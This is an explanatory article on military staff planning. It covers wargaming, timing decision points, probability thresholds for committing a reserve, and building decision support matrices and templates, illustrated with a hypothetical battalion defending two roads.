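Bies recommends adding boxes for these conditions to the bottom of the sketch note, which otherwise shows little besides troop movements. He gives an example of an attack that begins at a start line and later has to break through a minefield. When the staff plays the breach, it works out that the supporting force must destroy at least two tanks and three infantry fighting vehicles before the breach can begin. It also discovers that the crew of the breaching vehicle will have no chance to test the circuit of its explosive mine-clearing line charge after crossing the start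 line, so it goes back and makes the test a condition for starting the attack. If the staff had planned the events separately, it could easily have missed this problem until the crew reached the minefield.

The added detail also gives the matrix actions more useful than "commit the reserve". But if every function adds five conditions to every decision, the commander could wait for a complete set that never arrives. Boisselle has the commander review the list after the game and decide which conditions are a "must", meaning the action won't go ahead without them. For the southern move, a clear track would be a must, but a full load of mortar ammunition might not be.

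### Playing the enemy to lose

The main objection to this kind of wargaming is that staffs usually play the enemy in a way that reinforces the chosen plan and avoids situations that would lead to failure. Two officers who train units at the Joint Readiness Training Center make this objection in the From the Green Notebook essay, and they call the habit a form of confirmation bias. They give no count of wargames to support the claim, but it is easy to believe, since the players have often worked on the plan all night and the S2 answers to the same commander as everyone else.

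The wargame's rules also favor the friendly side. When friendly forces attack, they move, see the enemy's reaction, and can then revise their first move to get the best result. When they defend, the enemy moves last, but the U.S. Army tells the S2 to refine the event template, not to improve the enemy's course of action. This makes sense if the aim is to improve the friendly plan, but it also means that a successful turn is weak evidence that the plan would succeed against an enemy who learns as fast as the battalion.

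Bias especially harms the search for decision points. A staff that wargames against a feeble enemy can still coordinate its fuel, artillery and radios reasonably well, but it won't discover when the commander needs another option, because the first option always works. In the battalion's game, a cooperative S2 would have sent the tanks north both times, and the faulty trigger would have stayed in the order.

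The trainers recommend playing the plan until it fails, then working backward. The staff asks what the enemy did, what the terrain allowed, what state its own forces were in and when the failure became unavoidable. It uses the answers to choose indicators and set deadlines for reports. For the battalion, the S2 could have the southern column arrive half an hour earlier each time until the reserve company gets there too late. The staff would then know roughly how much delay the plan can tolerate.

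This needs a limit, because any plan fails if the S2 can add another hundred tanks. The S2 should change only what the enemy could change, such as the hour of departure, the road or the size of a feint. Playing to failure doesn't show how likely the failure is. A staff that loses twice on the southern road in the wargame has no reason to raise its 40% estimate of an attack there.

Several other precautions cost little:

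- The S2 briefs the leader on the enemy's plan before play begins and uses the same event matrix against each friendly plan. The U.S. Army suggests this to avoid surprises, but it also makes it harder to go easy on a favorite.
- The staff writes the criteria for comparing plans during mission analysis, before it has a plan to defend. Barton gives avoiding bias as the reason for this timing.
- Players record disadvantages as they appear and don't defend a plan because they wrote it or because they think the commander likes it.
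- Someone from outside the planning team challenges the assumptions. The Army recommends trained red team members where a unit has them, and a battalion without any could borrow an officer from a neighboring unit.

It also helps to wargame more than one enemy plan. The Army's guide advises spending a third of the available time on the main plan and two-thirds on branches and sequels. In a three-hour game, the battalion's staff would spend one hour on the northern attack it expects and two on everything else. The northern attack needs less time because the order already tells everyone what to do if it comes, though many staffs would find it hard to spend so little time on the attack they think most likely.

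### Plans that skip the game

Skipping the wargame may be a bigger problem than running a weak one. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, reports that observers from the Army's Mission Command Training Program found that divisions did not analyze their courses of action in most Warfighter exercises, which test the staffs of divisions and other large headquarters. Planners passed a rough plan to targeting, the process of choosing what to strike, when and with what. Units then fought from orders that lacked the detail they needed to coordinate or to exploit an opportunity.

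Harrell gives no number of exercises and doesn't compare divisions that wargamed with divisions that didn't, so wargaming's effect on results is uncertain. But his account of the causes is convincing. The planners had one working meeting a day and tried to develop and analyze a plan in the same session, although the analysis needs a finished plan. The cell responsible for the next fight had only five authorized posts and no regular meeting of its own. It was supposed to borrow experts from the rest of the staff, but they often didn't come. Harrell doesn't accept a shortage of people as an excuse, because some divisions have more than 580 authorized posts.

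The targeting meeting isn't a substitute for the wargame, although it also matches actions to times and places. It starts from a plan for the whole division and fits strikes and reconnaissance to it. If that plan puts the reserve on the wrong road, good targeting won't correct that. Harrell recommends that the cell for the next fight use its own meeting mainly for a tabletop wargame that turns the planners' day-by-day table into one with two-hour blocks before the targeting staff begins work.

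Smaller units also skip the game. Bies finds that units short of time typically shorten wargaming or omit it. The Company Leader describes commanders who save time by giving the staff a single course of action to develop. If the staff then plans against only one enemy course of action and the enemy picks another, the commander has to improvise once in contact with the enemy. Inexperience makes the shortage of time worse. In the U.S. Army's *Planning*, an article on preventable problems in the planning process, an observer says the staffs he watched had just formed and were going through the process for the first or second time.

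A staff with only one hour can still pick a few critical events and define the conditions for each, as Bies suggests. In a defense, these would typically be preparing the ground where the unit means to destroy the enemy, the defense itself, and the response to a breakthrough. The battalion could use its hour to wargame a breakthrough in which the enemy is on the southern road and the reserve is already moving north.

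Language models might make a short game easier to run, for example by drafting enemy reactions or listing ways for the plan to fail. A fair trial of whether they help would give the same plan to several staffs, some with a model and some without. Experienced officers, not told which staffs had used a model, would count the real failure points each staff found and the false ones it pursued. The number of suggestions and the speed of producing them would not be enough to show that a model helped. The S3 would still need to check every movement time, since a fluent description of a night march can include a speed that no column could sustain. If the same model had helped write the battalion's plan, the staff would also have reason to worry that its criticism would be too lenient.

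## Working out when to decide and on how much evidence

After the wargame, the S3 has to replace the provisional time for the reserve company's move south with a calculated one. The commander also has to decide how likely a southern attack must be before the move is worth the risk.

### Counting back from the TAI

The company can't affect a southern attack until it has received its order, got ready, driven to the southern TAI and taken up positions there. The enemy keeps moving meanwhile, so the commander has to choose while the enemy is still many kilometers away. According to *Decision Support Templating/Wargaming* (1995), an Army student outline, once the enemy has passed the decision point, it is usually too late for the option to have the effect the commander wanted.

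Smith (1994), in *DST/Wargaming (Defense)*, a lesson plan for new intelligence officers, has the staff work backward from the TAI. The staff adds up the time observers need to report, the time the S2 needs to assess the report, the time it takes to get a decision from the commander, and the time the force needs to act. The decision point goes at the last place where the commander can still choose, somewhere between the NAI and the TAI. In distances:

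- Distance from the decision point to the TAI = enemy speed × lead time
- Distance from the NAI to the TAI = enemy speed × (lead time + time to report and assess)

These are minimum distances. For the battalion, the lead time is 70 minutes:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Order the move | 10 |
| Get the company ready | 15 |
| Drive 12 km at 20 km/h | 36 |
| Deploy at the TAI | 9 |
| Total | 70 |

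The S2 expects the enemy to move at 12 km/h, between the 10 km/h of his past night marches and his official rate of 15 km/h. In 70 minutes he covers 14 km, so the decision point lies 14 km from the TAI. Reporting and assessing a sighting takes another 20 minutes, in which he covers 4 km, so the NAI has to be at least 18 km from the TAI.

The southern fork is only 16 km out. Suppose the enemy's leading vehicles reach it at 0300 with bridging equipment. The commander receives the S2's assessment at 0320 and orders the move, and the company is in position at 0430, ten minutes after the enemy reaches the TAI. To get the company there in time, the commander had to decide by 0310.

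This assumes that the enemy doesn't stop at the river. In one of the student outline's examples, an enemy needs half an hour to put in his bridges once he has brought them up. If this enemy took as long, and the scouts saw his trucks as soon as they arrived, the company would be 20 minutes early instead of 10 minutes late. But the scouts might not see the trucks until the bridge is nearly finished, so it is safer for the S3 to plan without counting on a delay at the river.

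Manuals differ on where to draw the decision point. The U.S. Army's FM 34-130 puts it where observers look for the sign, which is usually also the NAI, so the distance to the TAI has to cover the reporting time as well. By that rule, the battalion would draw its decision point at 18 km. Smith's placement fits the definition better, because the commander makes the choice when the enemy is 14 km out. Everyone has to know which rule the staff uses, because an officer who starts looking for the sign at a decision point drawn by Smith's rule will be 20 minutes late.

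Each option also has its own decision point, even when several options use the same TAI. If the mortars need six minutes to fire on the southern road, the commander can wait until the enemy is 1.2 km from the TAI before ordering them to fire. Smith calls a group of related decisions a decision point cluster and gives the example of an air strike, which also requires decisions about air defense, artillery and jamming.

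### Making up ten minutes

The battalion can close the gap by acting faster or by getting its warning earlier.

| Remedy | Minutes from sighting to company in position | Minutes from sighting to enemy at the TAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | 10 late |
| Get the company ready beforehand | 75 | 80 | 5 early |
| Start the company 4 km nearer the southern TAI | 78 | 80 | 2 early |
| Report and assess in 10 minutes | 80 | 80 | Just in time |
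| Find an equally good sign 18 km out | 90 | 90 | Just in time |

The early alert is probably the best of these, because a company that is ready to move is useful on either road. The commander can therefore order it with no evidence about the route and only a fair idea of when the enemy will come. This gives the battalion a reason to watch the enemy's assembly area, or to ask brigade to do so. A column leaving there is still 30 km from the fork, so the company has about two and a half hours' notice at 12 km/h. The alert could also be a trigger, since the two trainers in From the Green Notebook recommend delegating decisions as triggers where the commander is comfortable with the risk, and an unnecessary alert wastes little beyond fuel and sleep.

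Moving the company closer to the southern road has a greater downside if it also takes the company farther from the northern road, where the S2 thinks an attack is more likely. If the battalion has a crossroads with quick routes to both roads, putting the company there would avoid the problem.

Part of the 20 minutes goes to checking that the scouts really saw bridging trucks. Suppose the S2 skips the check to report faster, and the chance of a false or misleading sighting before a northern attack rises from 20% to 30%. A sighting would then raise the probability of a southern attack from 40% to only 64%, compared with 73% with the check. Saving time on the radio would be better, for example by having the scouts report directly to the command post.

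Earlier signs are often weaker evidence. Enemy patrols at the southern obstacles could appear as early as 2200, which leaves plenty of time to move the company, but on their own they raise the probability of a southern attack to only 57%. Trucks 2 km before the fork would also be an earlier sign, but scouts there might find it harder to tell whether the trucks are going to the river.

### If the enemy is faster

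The enemy's speed is the least certain number in the calculation, and small errors in it matter.

| Enemy speed | Decision point to TAI | NAI to TAI | Company's arrival after a sighting at the fork | Same, with an early alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 11.7 km | 15 km | 6 minutes early | 21 minutes early |
| 12 km/h | 14 km | 18 km | 10 minutes late | 5 minutes early |
| 15 km/h | 17.5 km | 22.5 km | 26 minutes late | 11 minutes late |
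| 18 km/h | 21 km | 27 km | 37 minutes late | 22 minutes late |

At 18 km/h, the enemy drives from the fork to the TAI in about 53 minutes and 20 seconds. Even with the early alert, the nearer starting position and the faster reports combined, the battalion would need 53 minutes, which leaves a margin of about 20 seconds, too little to rely on. The battalion would need a good sign much farther out, or more of its force in the south from the start.

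FM 34-130 includes rule-of-thumb figures, but the U.S. Army calls them a last resort. The manual gives the example of the Ardennes forest, which the British and French armies classified by rule of thumb in 1939 as unsuitable for German tank units. The Germans then attacked through it. The S3 should therefore calculate the decision point for a plausible fast march as well as the expected one, and correct the decision point once the enemy starts moving. If a drone shows that the column took 33 minutes instead of 50 to cover its first 10 km, the battalion knows well before the column reaches the fork that it is moving at 18 km/h.

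The battalion's own plan affects the enemy's speed too. Smith reminds intelligence officers to adjust expected times wherever friendly forces plan to stop the enemy or let them through. A 15-minute delay at an obstacle between the fork and the TAI would give the company 15 more minutes, unless the enemy found a way around the obstacle.

The staff also has to choose whether to tie the decision to a clock time or to the enemy's position. The student outline recommends tying actions to events, because shifting artillery fire at a fixed hour to protect helicopters won't protect them if they take off late. Similarly, if the enemy starts an hour late, a commander told to "decide by 0310" will decide an hour too soon. "Decide when he is 14 km from the TAI" still works in that case, but neither instruction is right if the enemy's speed changes.

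### How sure the commander has to be

With the early alert, the commander has the report from the fork in time to use it. But the report is still uncertain, and either mistake would do harm. Suppose the commander puts the loss from sending the company south when the attack comes in the north at 10, perhaps because the northern road leads to the brigade's supply base. The loss from leaving the company on the northern plan when the attack comes in the south is 5, and a correct choice loses nothing. The units could be vehicles or hours of delay, since only the ratio of the two losses matters.

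Let *p* be the probability of a southern attack. Sending the company south has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − *p*), and keeping it for the north has an expected loss of 5 × *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 10 ÷ (10 + 5), or about 67%, and above that the commander should send the company south. In general, the threshold is the loss from wrongly acting divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly not acting. This arithmetic, like Bayes' rule, is an addition to doctrine.

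Applied to the S2's probabilities, the threshold gives these choices:

| Evidence | Probability of a southern attack | Where to send the company |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 40% | North |
| No bridging equipment at the fork, good visibility | 14% | North |
| Patrols at the southern obstacles only | 57% | North |
| Bridging equipment at the fork | 73% | South |
| The same, if a northern attack has an even chance of a southern feint | 52% | North |
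| Bridging equipment and patrols | 84% | South |
| The same, with the same chance of a feint | 54% | North |

The unchecked report is also not enough, since 64% is just below the threshold. The checked report falls short too under the less confident estimates of 70% and 30%, which gave 61%. If a modest change in a guess would reverse the decision, the S2 should tell the commander so when reporting the 73%.

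The commander's estimates of how bad each mistake would be are also guesses. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold falls to 50%, and the patrols alone would justify moving the company. If the southern mistake is twice as bad as the other, the threshold is 33%. The company should then go south even without a report, and the battalion's plan has the wrong default. Asking the commander for rough estimates before the operation is a good way to find this out.

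The calculation also shows how much the scouts at the fork are worth. Without them, the company is on the wrong road on 40 nights in 100. If their reports arrive in time and no feint is likely, that falls to 20 nights: 12 when it goes south by mistake and 8 when it stays north by mistake. The expected loss falls by only a fifth, from 2.0 to 1.6 a night, because moving south by mistake does twice as much harm as staying north by mistake. If the reports arrive too late to use, the battalion gains nothing from them.

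Some decisions need very little evidence. In a wargame example in the student outline, the staff plans to put soldiers in full chemical protection 20 minutes before a critical event. The commander doesn't want them to wear it unnecessarily and asks whether the S2 can determine "with certainty" when and where the enemy will use chemical weapons. The staff makes this question a PIR and gives the order to suit up its own decision point. But certainty is surely too high a standard. If being caught without the suits is 50 times as bad as wearing them for nothing, the order is justified once the probability of a chemical attack reaches about 2%.

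### What waiting buys and what it loses

The commander loses nothing by waiting until the decision point, as long as the times are right, and another report may arrive before then. Smith notes that a commander can't decide until there are some indicators to go on. So the commander shouldn't send the company south early based on the patrols if there is still time to hear from the fork.

As reports arrive after the decision point, the commander may become more certain but have fewer ways to respond. Suppose the scouts see bridging equipment at the fork at 0200. The enemy is due at the TAI at 0320 and the alerted company needs 55 minutes, so the commander must decide by 0225. The assessment arrives at 0220 and gives a 73% probability of a southern attack.

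The commander could instead wait for the observers on the northern road to report. If that road is still empty at 0300, and this evidence is independent of the sighting at the fork, the probability of a southern attack is 96% by the S2's estimates. The staff would receive the observers' report at 0320, as the enemy's leading vehicles reach the TAI. The company would still need 55 minutes to get into position.

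Deciding at 0220 has an expected loss of 2.7. If a decision at 0320 would get the company there too late to help, waiting until then has an expected loss of 3.6, the same as never moving it. The information gained by waiting is accurate but can't improve the result.

If the enemy may be feinting, the sighting at the fork puts the chance of a southern attack at only 52%. The commander then has more reason to wait for the second report, because an empty northern road would raise the chance to 91%. But that report arrives at 0320, and the decision is due at 0225. Unless the battalion finds a way to watch the northern road farther out, the commander has to keep the company positioned for a northern attack and accept nearly even odds of a southern one.

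When reports don't settle the question, the U.S. Army's FM 34-130 tells the staff either to give the observers a new task or to make an educated guess from the available information. With five minutes left, only the guess is realistic. If the commander doesn't choose, the plan sends the company north by default, so hesitating has the same result as deciding against the southern move.

However, a decision point is rarely as sharp as it looks on the map, because a company that arrives ten minutes late may still stop a breakthrough. Suppose a report ten minutes after the decision point would settle which road the enemy was using, and waiting for it did no harm in the north. If arriving late in the south means a loss of 2, waiting has an expected loss of about 1.5, compared with 2.7 for moving at once on a 73% probability. Waiting would be better as long as the loss from lateness was below 3.75.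 The staff should therefore tell the commander the last time the company can leave and still arrive before the enemy, and what happens if it is 10 or 20 minutes late.

Baillergeon and Sutherland (2007) describe late decisions as a common problem in their article on tactics, *Decision-Making and the Power of CCIR*. They blame poor planning, weak tracking of the battle, timid leaders and a lack of trust in subordinates, and write that a "70% solution" in time is far better than a perfect one a minute late. That 70% describes how good the plan is, not how probable the enemy's attack is, so its closeness to the battalion's 67% is a coincidence. A commander who required a 70% probability before every decision would put soldiers into chemical suits much too late.

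Some commanders can avoid making the whole choice at once. Alex (2000), in *Process and Procedure*, a thesis by an Army major, reprints an example from the National Training Center, where the resident opposing force attacked as a motorized rifle regiment with barely more strength than the defenders. Its commander had five plans and made four successive decisions:

1. Reconnaissance found infantry and obstacles at one pass, so the commander dropped the plan that used it. A southern attack also looked unlikely, and the commander sent two supporting task forces north, to places that all three northern plans needed.
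2. Reports at first light ruled out the southern plan.
3. As the regiment moved toward a pass that the three remaining plans shared, a defending company team shifted position and blocked one of them.
4. Two plans were left, both through the same valley. When two defending units moved toward one exit, the commander took the other, a road wide enough for a single vehicle, and the regiment reached its objective.

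The commander could keep the last choice open because the remaining plans used the same ground for so long. Each early move was useful for several plans, so the commander lost little by making it before the reports were complete. This single exercise is limited evidence for the method, because instructors picked it as an illustration and the attackers also used chemical weapons to slow the defenders' moves. Alex doesn't compare it with attacks in which the commander chose one plan at the start.

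With one company and two roads, the battalion has fewer steps it can take. It can still ready the company when the enemy leaves his assembly area, and perhaps move it to a crossroads that serves both roads, before the commander has to choose one.

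## Filling in the template and the matrix

After the wargame, the battalion has the XO's handwritten rows, the S3's distances and the commander's threshold of about 67% for sending the reserve company south. The staff has to fit all of this onto one page and one map that a tired officer can read.

### The columns

The matrix has no single standard layout. The table compares Boisselle's layout with the sample matrices in the U.S. Army's 2020 staff guide and the U.S. Marine Corps planning manual, *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026).

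| Column | Boisselle | U.S. Army | U.S. Marine Corps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Decision point | Decision point | Event |
| Decision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enemy conditions | Yes | "If the enemy does..." | The event itself |
| Friendly conditions | Yes | "And my forces are..." | No |
| Information requirement | No | Yes | No |
| Location | Yes | No | TAI only |
| NAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Observer | Yes | No | No |
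| Time | No | No | Earliest and latest |
| Resulting actions | No | "Then we..." | Yes |

None of the three has every column, so a staff that copies one will probably have to add to it. The battalion needs eight.

*Number.* The number on the page has to match the number on the map. It identifies the decision but doesn't fix the order in which decisions come up.

*Decision.* The entry should name an act, such as "send the reserve company south". The U.S. Army wants one action per decision. Naming the decision-maker also helps if it isn't the unit's own commander. *Decisions and the Decision Support Template* (Baillergeon and Sutherland, 2011) works through a light infantry company's defense of two forest roads. The third decision point on the company's map belongs to the battalion commander, who controls the reserve.

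*Enemy and friendly conditions.* These must be exact enough for two officers to agree on whether they hold. In the U.S. Army's sample, the commander commits the reserve if the enemy crosses a certain line and 1st Battalion "is at 60% combat power". This presumably means 60% or less, but an officer could read it otherwise. In the same sample, the force goes over to the defense if more than a reinforced company holds an objective, and attacks if less than a company does. If exactly one company holds it, neither row applies. That may be deliberate, since the force can carry on as it is, but the staff should check for such gaps.

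On the website Armchair General, "if, and, then" means that if a situation occurs, and certain forces are available, then the commander must decide. In the U.S. Army's table, "then" instead introduces what the force does after the commander has decided, so a hurried reader could mistake the Army's row for an automatic rule.

*Location.* Boisselle enters the place where the action happens, but in the 1997 definition it is the location of the decision point. For the battalion, with the reserve company on alert, the two places are 11 km apart. The heading should make clear which one the staff means.

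The staff pairs each named area of interest (NAI) with the unit that watches it, so the executive officer (XO) knows whom to call if a report is missing.

*Latest time.* The battalion records the enemy's distance from the TAI, as calculated earlier, and adds a clock time as a rough guide. The Marine Corps' "no later than" is the latest hour at which the staff expects the enemy event, so a commander who treats it as a deadline for deciding could decide hours too late. The expected times can also be miscopied. In the Marine manual's invented scenario, the event matrix has the enemy seizing a road junction as early as 14 hours after the operation begins, but the decision support matrix gives the earliest time as 18 hours. The staff may have refined its estimate in the wargame, but if so it should have corrected both tables.

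### Two decisions in an attack

Boisselle's sample matrix has two rows, for a force that has to break through an obstacle. Written out in plain words and turned on its side, it looks like this:

| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Attack along Axis Red or Axis White | Carry out the breach |
| Enemy conditions | Observers have identified the infantry strongpoint, the obstacles and the direct-fire weapons | Smoke blinds two platoons; fire suppresses a company |
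| Friendly conditions | Scouts and a fire support team at their observation posts; ground radar in position; mortars set near a checkpoint | Mine-clearing charge prepared; fire support team in position; protective radar zone active; scouts at their post; air defense vehicles set; three company teams at their assigned places |
| Location | Phase Line Sue | Phase Line Bob |
| NAI and observer | NAIs 5 and 6, scouts; NAI 10, engineers; NAI 11, a team that spots targets for artillery | NAI 7, Team B; NAI 8, a fire support team |

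An axis is a general route of attack, and a phase line is a line on the map that units use to coordinate their progress.

The conditions for the first decision are mostly about what the commander knows. The XO can use them to judge when the commander has enough information to choose, but not which findings favor Red. If the scouts find the strongpoint on one axis and a deep minefield on the other, the commander still has to weigh them. The staff could add a line such as "White if the strongpoint covers Red", which would make the choice faster but might keep the commander from considering something the staff hadn't thought of.

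The conditions for the breach concern readiness. Smoke and suppressing fire keep the enemy from shooting the engineers at the obstacle. The mine-clearing charge blasts a lane through the mines. The radar zone covers the breach site so that artillery can quickly fire back at enemy guns that shell it. The scouts watch for a counterattack. Team B is in position to fire in support, and the other two teams presumably make the breach and go through it. "Suppressed" is the weakest entry, because the officers watching may disagree about whether the enemy is unable to shoot back. A count, such as the destroyed tanks and fighting vehicles in Bies's example, is easier to check, though a staff can count the wrong thing.

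### What has to be true before acting

Boisselle sensibly doesn't expect every condition to be perfect before the commander acts. If each of the breach's eight friendly conditions has a 90% chance of being ready at the deadline, independently of the others, all eight will be ready only 43% of the time. If the commander treats only two as musts, both will be ready 81% of the time.

Bies distinguishes between conditions that are essential to the mission and those that enhance it. A simple test is to ask the commander, "Would you still go without this?" For the breach, the mine-clearing charge is probably essential unless the engineers have another way through. The air defense vehicles might be essential against an enemy with helicopters, but only helpful against one with no aircraft. The answers depend on the operation, so a staff can't take the essential conditions from a standard list.

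The sample matrix doesn't show which entries are musts, though adding "(must)" after an entry takes almost no space. The staff should also decide what happens if a must isn't met. For example, if the only track to the southern road is blocked, the reserve company stays north.

Some conditions change the deadline without ruling out the action. If the battalion's reserve company is on alert, the commander can wait to decide until the enemy is 11 km from the TAI. Otherwise, the commander has to decide at 14 km.

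### Triggers

Barton distinguishes triggers as needing no further analysis once their conditions are met. This test is more useful than asking whether the action departs from the main plan.

A trigger works well if the observer can recognize the condition, the response is right whatever else is happening, and a mistake does little harm. Mortar fire on the southern TAI is a good candidate. The mortars need six minutes, in which the enemy drives 1.2 km. If the S2 first has to spend 20 minutes assessing the observer's report, the enemy drives another 4 km, so the observer has to spot the enemy more than 5 km from the TAI. It is much easier to let the observer call for fire directly.

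A decision is better if the same report can mean different things or the action uses up something the commander can't replace. Moving the reserve south meets both conditions.

Writers use the word "trigger" inconsistently. In Baillergeon and Sutherland's example, the second decision point is the commander's choice of where to direct artillery at the enemy's last company. But they add that a sighting at one NAI triggers fire on one TAI, and a sighting at another NAI triggers fire on a second TAI, which makes two triggers by Barton's definition. In an article in the Army magazine Engineer, planners develop a trigger to help the commander decide, so the word means a cue. A platoon leader who had learned Barton's definition might act on such a cue without waiting for the commander, so the order should define the term.

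The battalion has three triggers. The reserve company goes on alert when a column leaves the enemy's assembly area, it moves north when at least ten tanks cross the line on the northern road, and the mortars fire when the enemy is 1.2 km from the southern TAI. If the commander has already sent the company south when ten tanks cross the northern line, the company has two valid orders. Sending it south should therefore cancel the northern trigger, and only the commander should be able to call the company back.

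### More than "commit the reserve"

Bies complains that most units fill the "then" column with general phrases, such as "commit the reserve" or "execute branch plan". The official U.S. Army and Marine Corps samples do the same. The Army's response is to commit the reserve to 1st Battalion's area, and the Marine Corps' is for two divisions to "execute branch plan HAWK". These entries might be enough if a detailed plan is attached. Otherwise the staff has to work out routes, fuel, artillery and radio calls while the enemy is attacking.

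Bies recommends listing the actions of each warfighting function, the Army's term for the main kinds of work in an operation. For the southern move, the staff might write:

| Function | Action once the commander decides |
|---|---|
| Command and control | S3 sends the code word, cancels the northern trigger, and informs brigade and both forward companies |
| Movement | Reserve company drives south and takes positions at the TAI |
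| Intelligence | Drone follows the southern column; scouts on the northern road stay |
| Fires | Mortars give the southern TAI first priority |
| Sustainment | Ammunition truck and ambulance follow the company |
| Protection | Southern company sends guides and warns its soldiers not to fire on the arriving vehicles |

The ten minutes the S3 allowed for ordering the move are enough only if this work is already done. With the early alert, the company reaches the TAI five minutes before the enemy. If the staff needs another ten minutes to find a route and write an order, the company arrives five minutes late. Bies reports no timings of units with thin and detailed matrices, so it's uncertain how much time a real staff would save. He also argues that people who are cold, tired and hungry can fall back on work they did earlier, which is hard to dispute. Major Robert Rose makes the same recommendation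 in a podcast episode listed on DVIDS, the US military's media service, and adds that units should rehearse the branches so that each subordinate knows its part.

The column can also get too long. The S3 needs to know that the ammunition truck follows the company, but not where each driver parks. A reasonable limit is to include only actions that another unit has to know about or that have to start immediately, and to let the reserve company's commander work out the rest.

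### The battalion's three decisions

With these entries, the battalion can complete its matrix. Besides the southern move, it plans for a withdrawal to a second defensive line and for a counterattack after a successful defense.

| No. | Decision | Enemy conditions | Friendly conditions | Location of action | NAI and observer | Latest time | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send reserve south | S2 puts the chance of a southern attack above 67%, usually after a checked sighting of bridging equipment | Reserve still uncommitted and able to fight (must); track clear (must); mortars in range | Southern TAI | NAI 1, first scout team, drone as backup; NAI 2, second scout team | Enemy 11 km from the TAI, or 0325 if he passes the fork at 0300 | As listed above |
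| 2 | Withdraw to second line | Enemy is past a forward company and the reserve can't stop him | Brigade has agreed (must); routes open (must); second line prepared | Second line, 6 km to the rear | NAI 4, the ground behind the forward companies; companies, drone as backup | Enemy 3 km short of the second line | Northern company moves first; reserve delays the enemy; mortars lay smoke; supply trucks leave early; engineers close the roads behind the last unit |
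| 3 | Counterattack to the southern fork | Attack has stopped; less than a company remains south of the river; no fresh column close enough to interfere | One company with at least 70% of its vehicles (must); fuel and ammunition restocked (must); brigade artillery available | Southern fork | NAI 1, first scout team; NAI 5, exit of the assembly area, brigade | Fresh column 24 km from the fork | Strongest company attacks; another holds the TAI; mortars move forward; engineers open lanes in the battalion's own obstacles; ambulances follow |

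The second and third rows need a few more invented figures. Suppose the companies take 45 minutes to reach and man the second line, and the enemy, who now has to fight his way forward, advances at 4 km/h. The commander then has to order the withdrawal while the enemy is at least 3 km away, the distance he covers in 45 minutes. This decision depends mainly on the battalion's own condition. The reserve may have lost too many vehicles to stop the enemy, even if the S2 sees no change in him. Brigade's agreement is a must because the battalion would be giving up ground it has orders to defend, and the staff should ask for it beforehand.

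For the counterattack, suppose the company needs two hours to get ready, reach the fork and take it. A fresh enemy column driving at 12 km/h from its assembly area, 30 km away, would reach the fork in two and a half hours. The commander therefore has 30 minutes after the column leaves to order the counterattack, and reporting its departure takes 20 of them, which leaves 10. If no new column appears, the commander can wait much longer, though the enemy can use the extra time to dig in.

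The rows also affect one another. If the reserve company has moved south and lost half its vehicles, the third decision needs a different company, and if the battalion has withdrawn, the counterattack has to start 6 km farther back. The staff should read down the friendly conditions after each decision and cross out any that are no longer possible.

### On the map

The template shows the same decisions on a map. The U.S. Army marks each decision point with a numbered star, and suggests a diamond with the same number for the moment when friendly forces start to move, if that comes later than the decision. If the staff places both symbols according to the enemy's position, the star for the southern move is 11 km from the TAI and the diamond is 9 km from it, because the enemy drives 2 km while the S3 gives the order. The staff also adds the NAIs, the TAIs and the time phase lines.

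Baillergeon and Sutherland's template shows how these marks work together. Scouts watch a fork, NAI 1, where the enemy splits three companies between the two roads. The defending commander can tell which road has the main attack by which way the last company turns, so this is the first decision point. Two more NAIs cover that company's possible routes, to a ford or around it. If at least one company passes a certain time phase line, the defenders call the battalion commander about the reserve.

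Boisselle prefers the table partly because the XO can fill it in during the wargame, while the S2 and S3 sections have to draw the template when they also have other products to finish. He also finds a template hard to distribute and to use in a rehearsal. A table can go out in a warning order, the early notice that lets subordinate units start preparing.

On the map, the staff can see distances change, an advantage he underrates. If the enemy is already near the star at 0310, the XO knows the clock time of 0325 is wrong. The map also shows when two units would need the same road. In the battalion's plan, the reserve company drives south on the only track just as the southern company's wounded may be coming back along it. The table lists those movements in different cells, so the conflict is easy to miss.

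A small unit should probably send the matrix to everyone and keep one simple template in the command post. The article in Engineer treats the matrix as part of the template, which works if the numbers on both match. If time is too short for both, the battalion should finish the matrix first, because a star marking a decision point on the map is of little use to someone who doesn't know the conditions for that decision.

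### Other services and allies

The US services share most of their vocabulary, but their sample matrices differ in emphasis. The Marine Corps matrix goes straight from an enemy event to the friendly action. It is quick to read, but it omits friendly conditions, which could mislead a commander whose reserve is out of fuel. The manual's text ties each decision to reconnaissance and the commander's critical information requirements, but the sample matrix has no columns for them.

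NATO countries use both shared and national planning procedures. According to CIMIC-COE, the alliance's center for civil-military cooperation, units up to corps level use the APP-28 procedure, and larger land headquarters typically use the COPD. The entry for *decision support template* in Sõnaveeb, an Estonian online dictionary, gives the American definition and an Estonian translation, so at least one ally has borrowed the term, though its tables may not have the same columns as the American ones.

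The British Army's formal planning process is the combat estimate, or Seven Questions. *Decisions, decisions….and even more decisions*, a study of digital planning software, describes planners working through questions such as what the enemy is doing and why. RallyPoint's *The British Way of War*, an article reposted on a military networking site, describes British staffs using decision support matrices for "decision point tactics", in which the commander doesn't commit to a course of action until the enemy's intention is clear. Each decision point needs several branch plans, and the article warns that at division level this could overwhelm the subordinate formations. The method assumes that the enemy's intention becomes clear in time. If the enemy feints at the southern fork, the battalion's deadline passes while the odds are still nearly even.

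### The synchronization matrix and the execution checklist

The synchronization matrix from the wargame shows what every unit does in each block of time if the plan goes as expected. The decision support matrix covers the points where the commander may have to make a decision. An older Army lesson plan in the Federation of American Scientists archive lists the decision support template and the synchronization matrix as the two major products of the wargame. A staff that makes only those two has to record the conditions for each decision elsewhere.

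During the operation, many units also use an *execution checklist*, a list of events in the order in which units should report them. In the Marine Corps, the staff uses the completed synchronization matrix to write the checklist, which becomes Annex X of the order. The battalion's checklist would follow the northern plan. The southern move would be a separate block of lines that the S3 starts using only if the commander makes the first decision:

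| Line | Event | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Reserve company leaves for the south | Ammunition truck and ambulance move |
| 210 | Reserve company is halfway | Southern company sends guides |
| 220 | Reserve company is in position at the TAI | Southern company adjusts its fires |

Numbering by tens leaves room for lines the staff adds after a rehearsal. Bies recommends wider gaps between line numbers because, on the typical brigade checklist, any change after the rehearsal means renumbering every event. He also faults that checklist for including only troop movements and for having a column on backup communications filled with "no change". He would add planned times and the later events that each line triggers, as in the last column here, so that units can start without waiting for another order.

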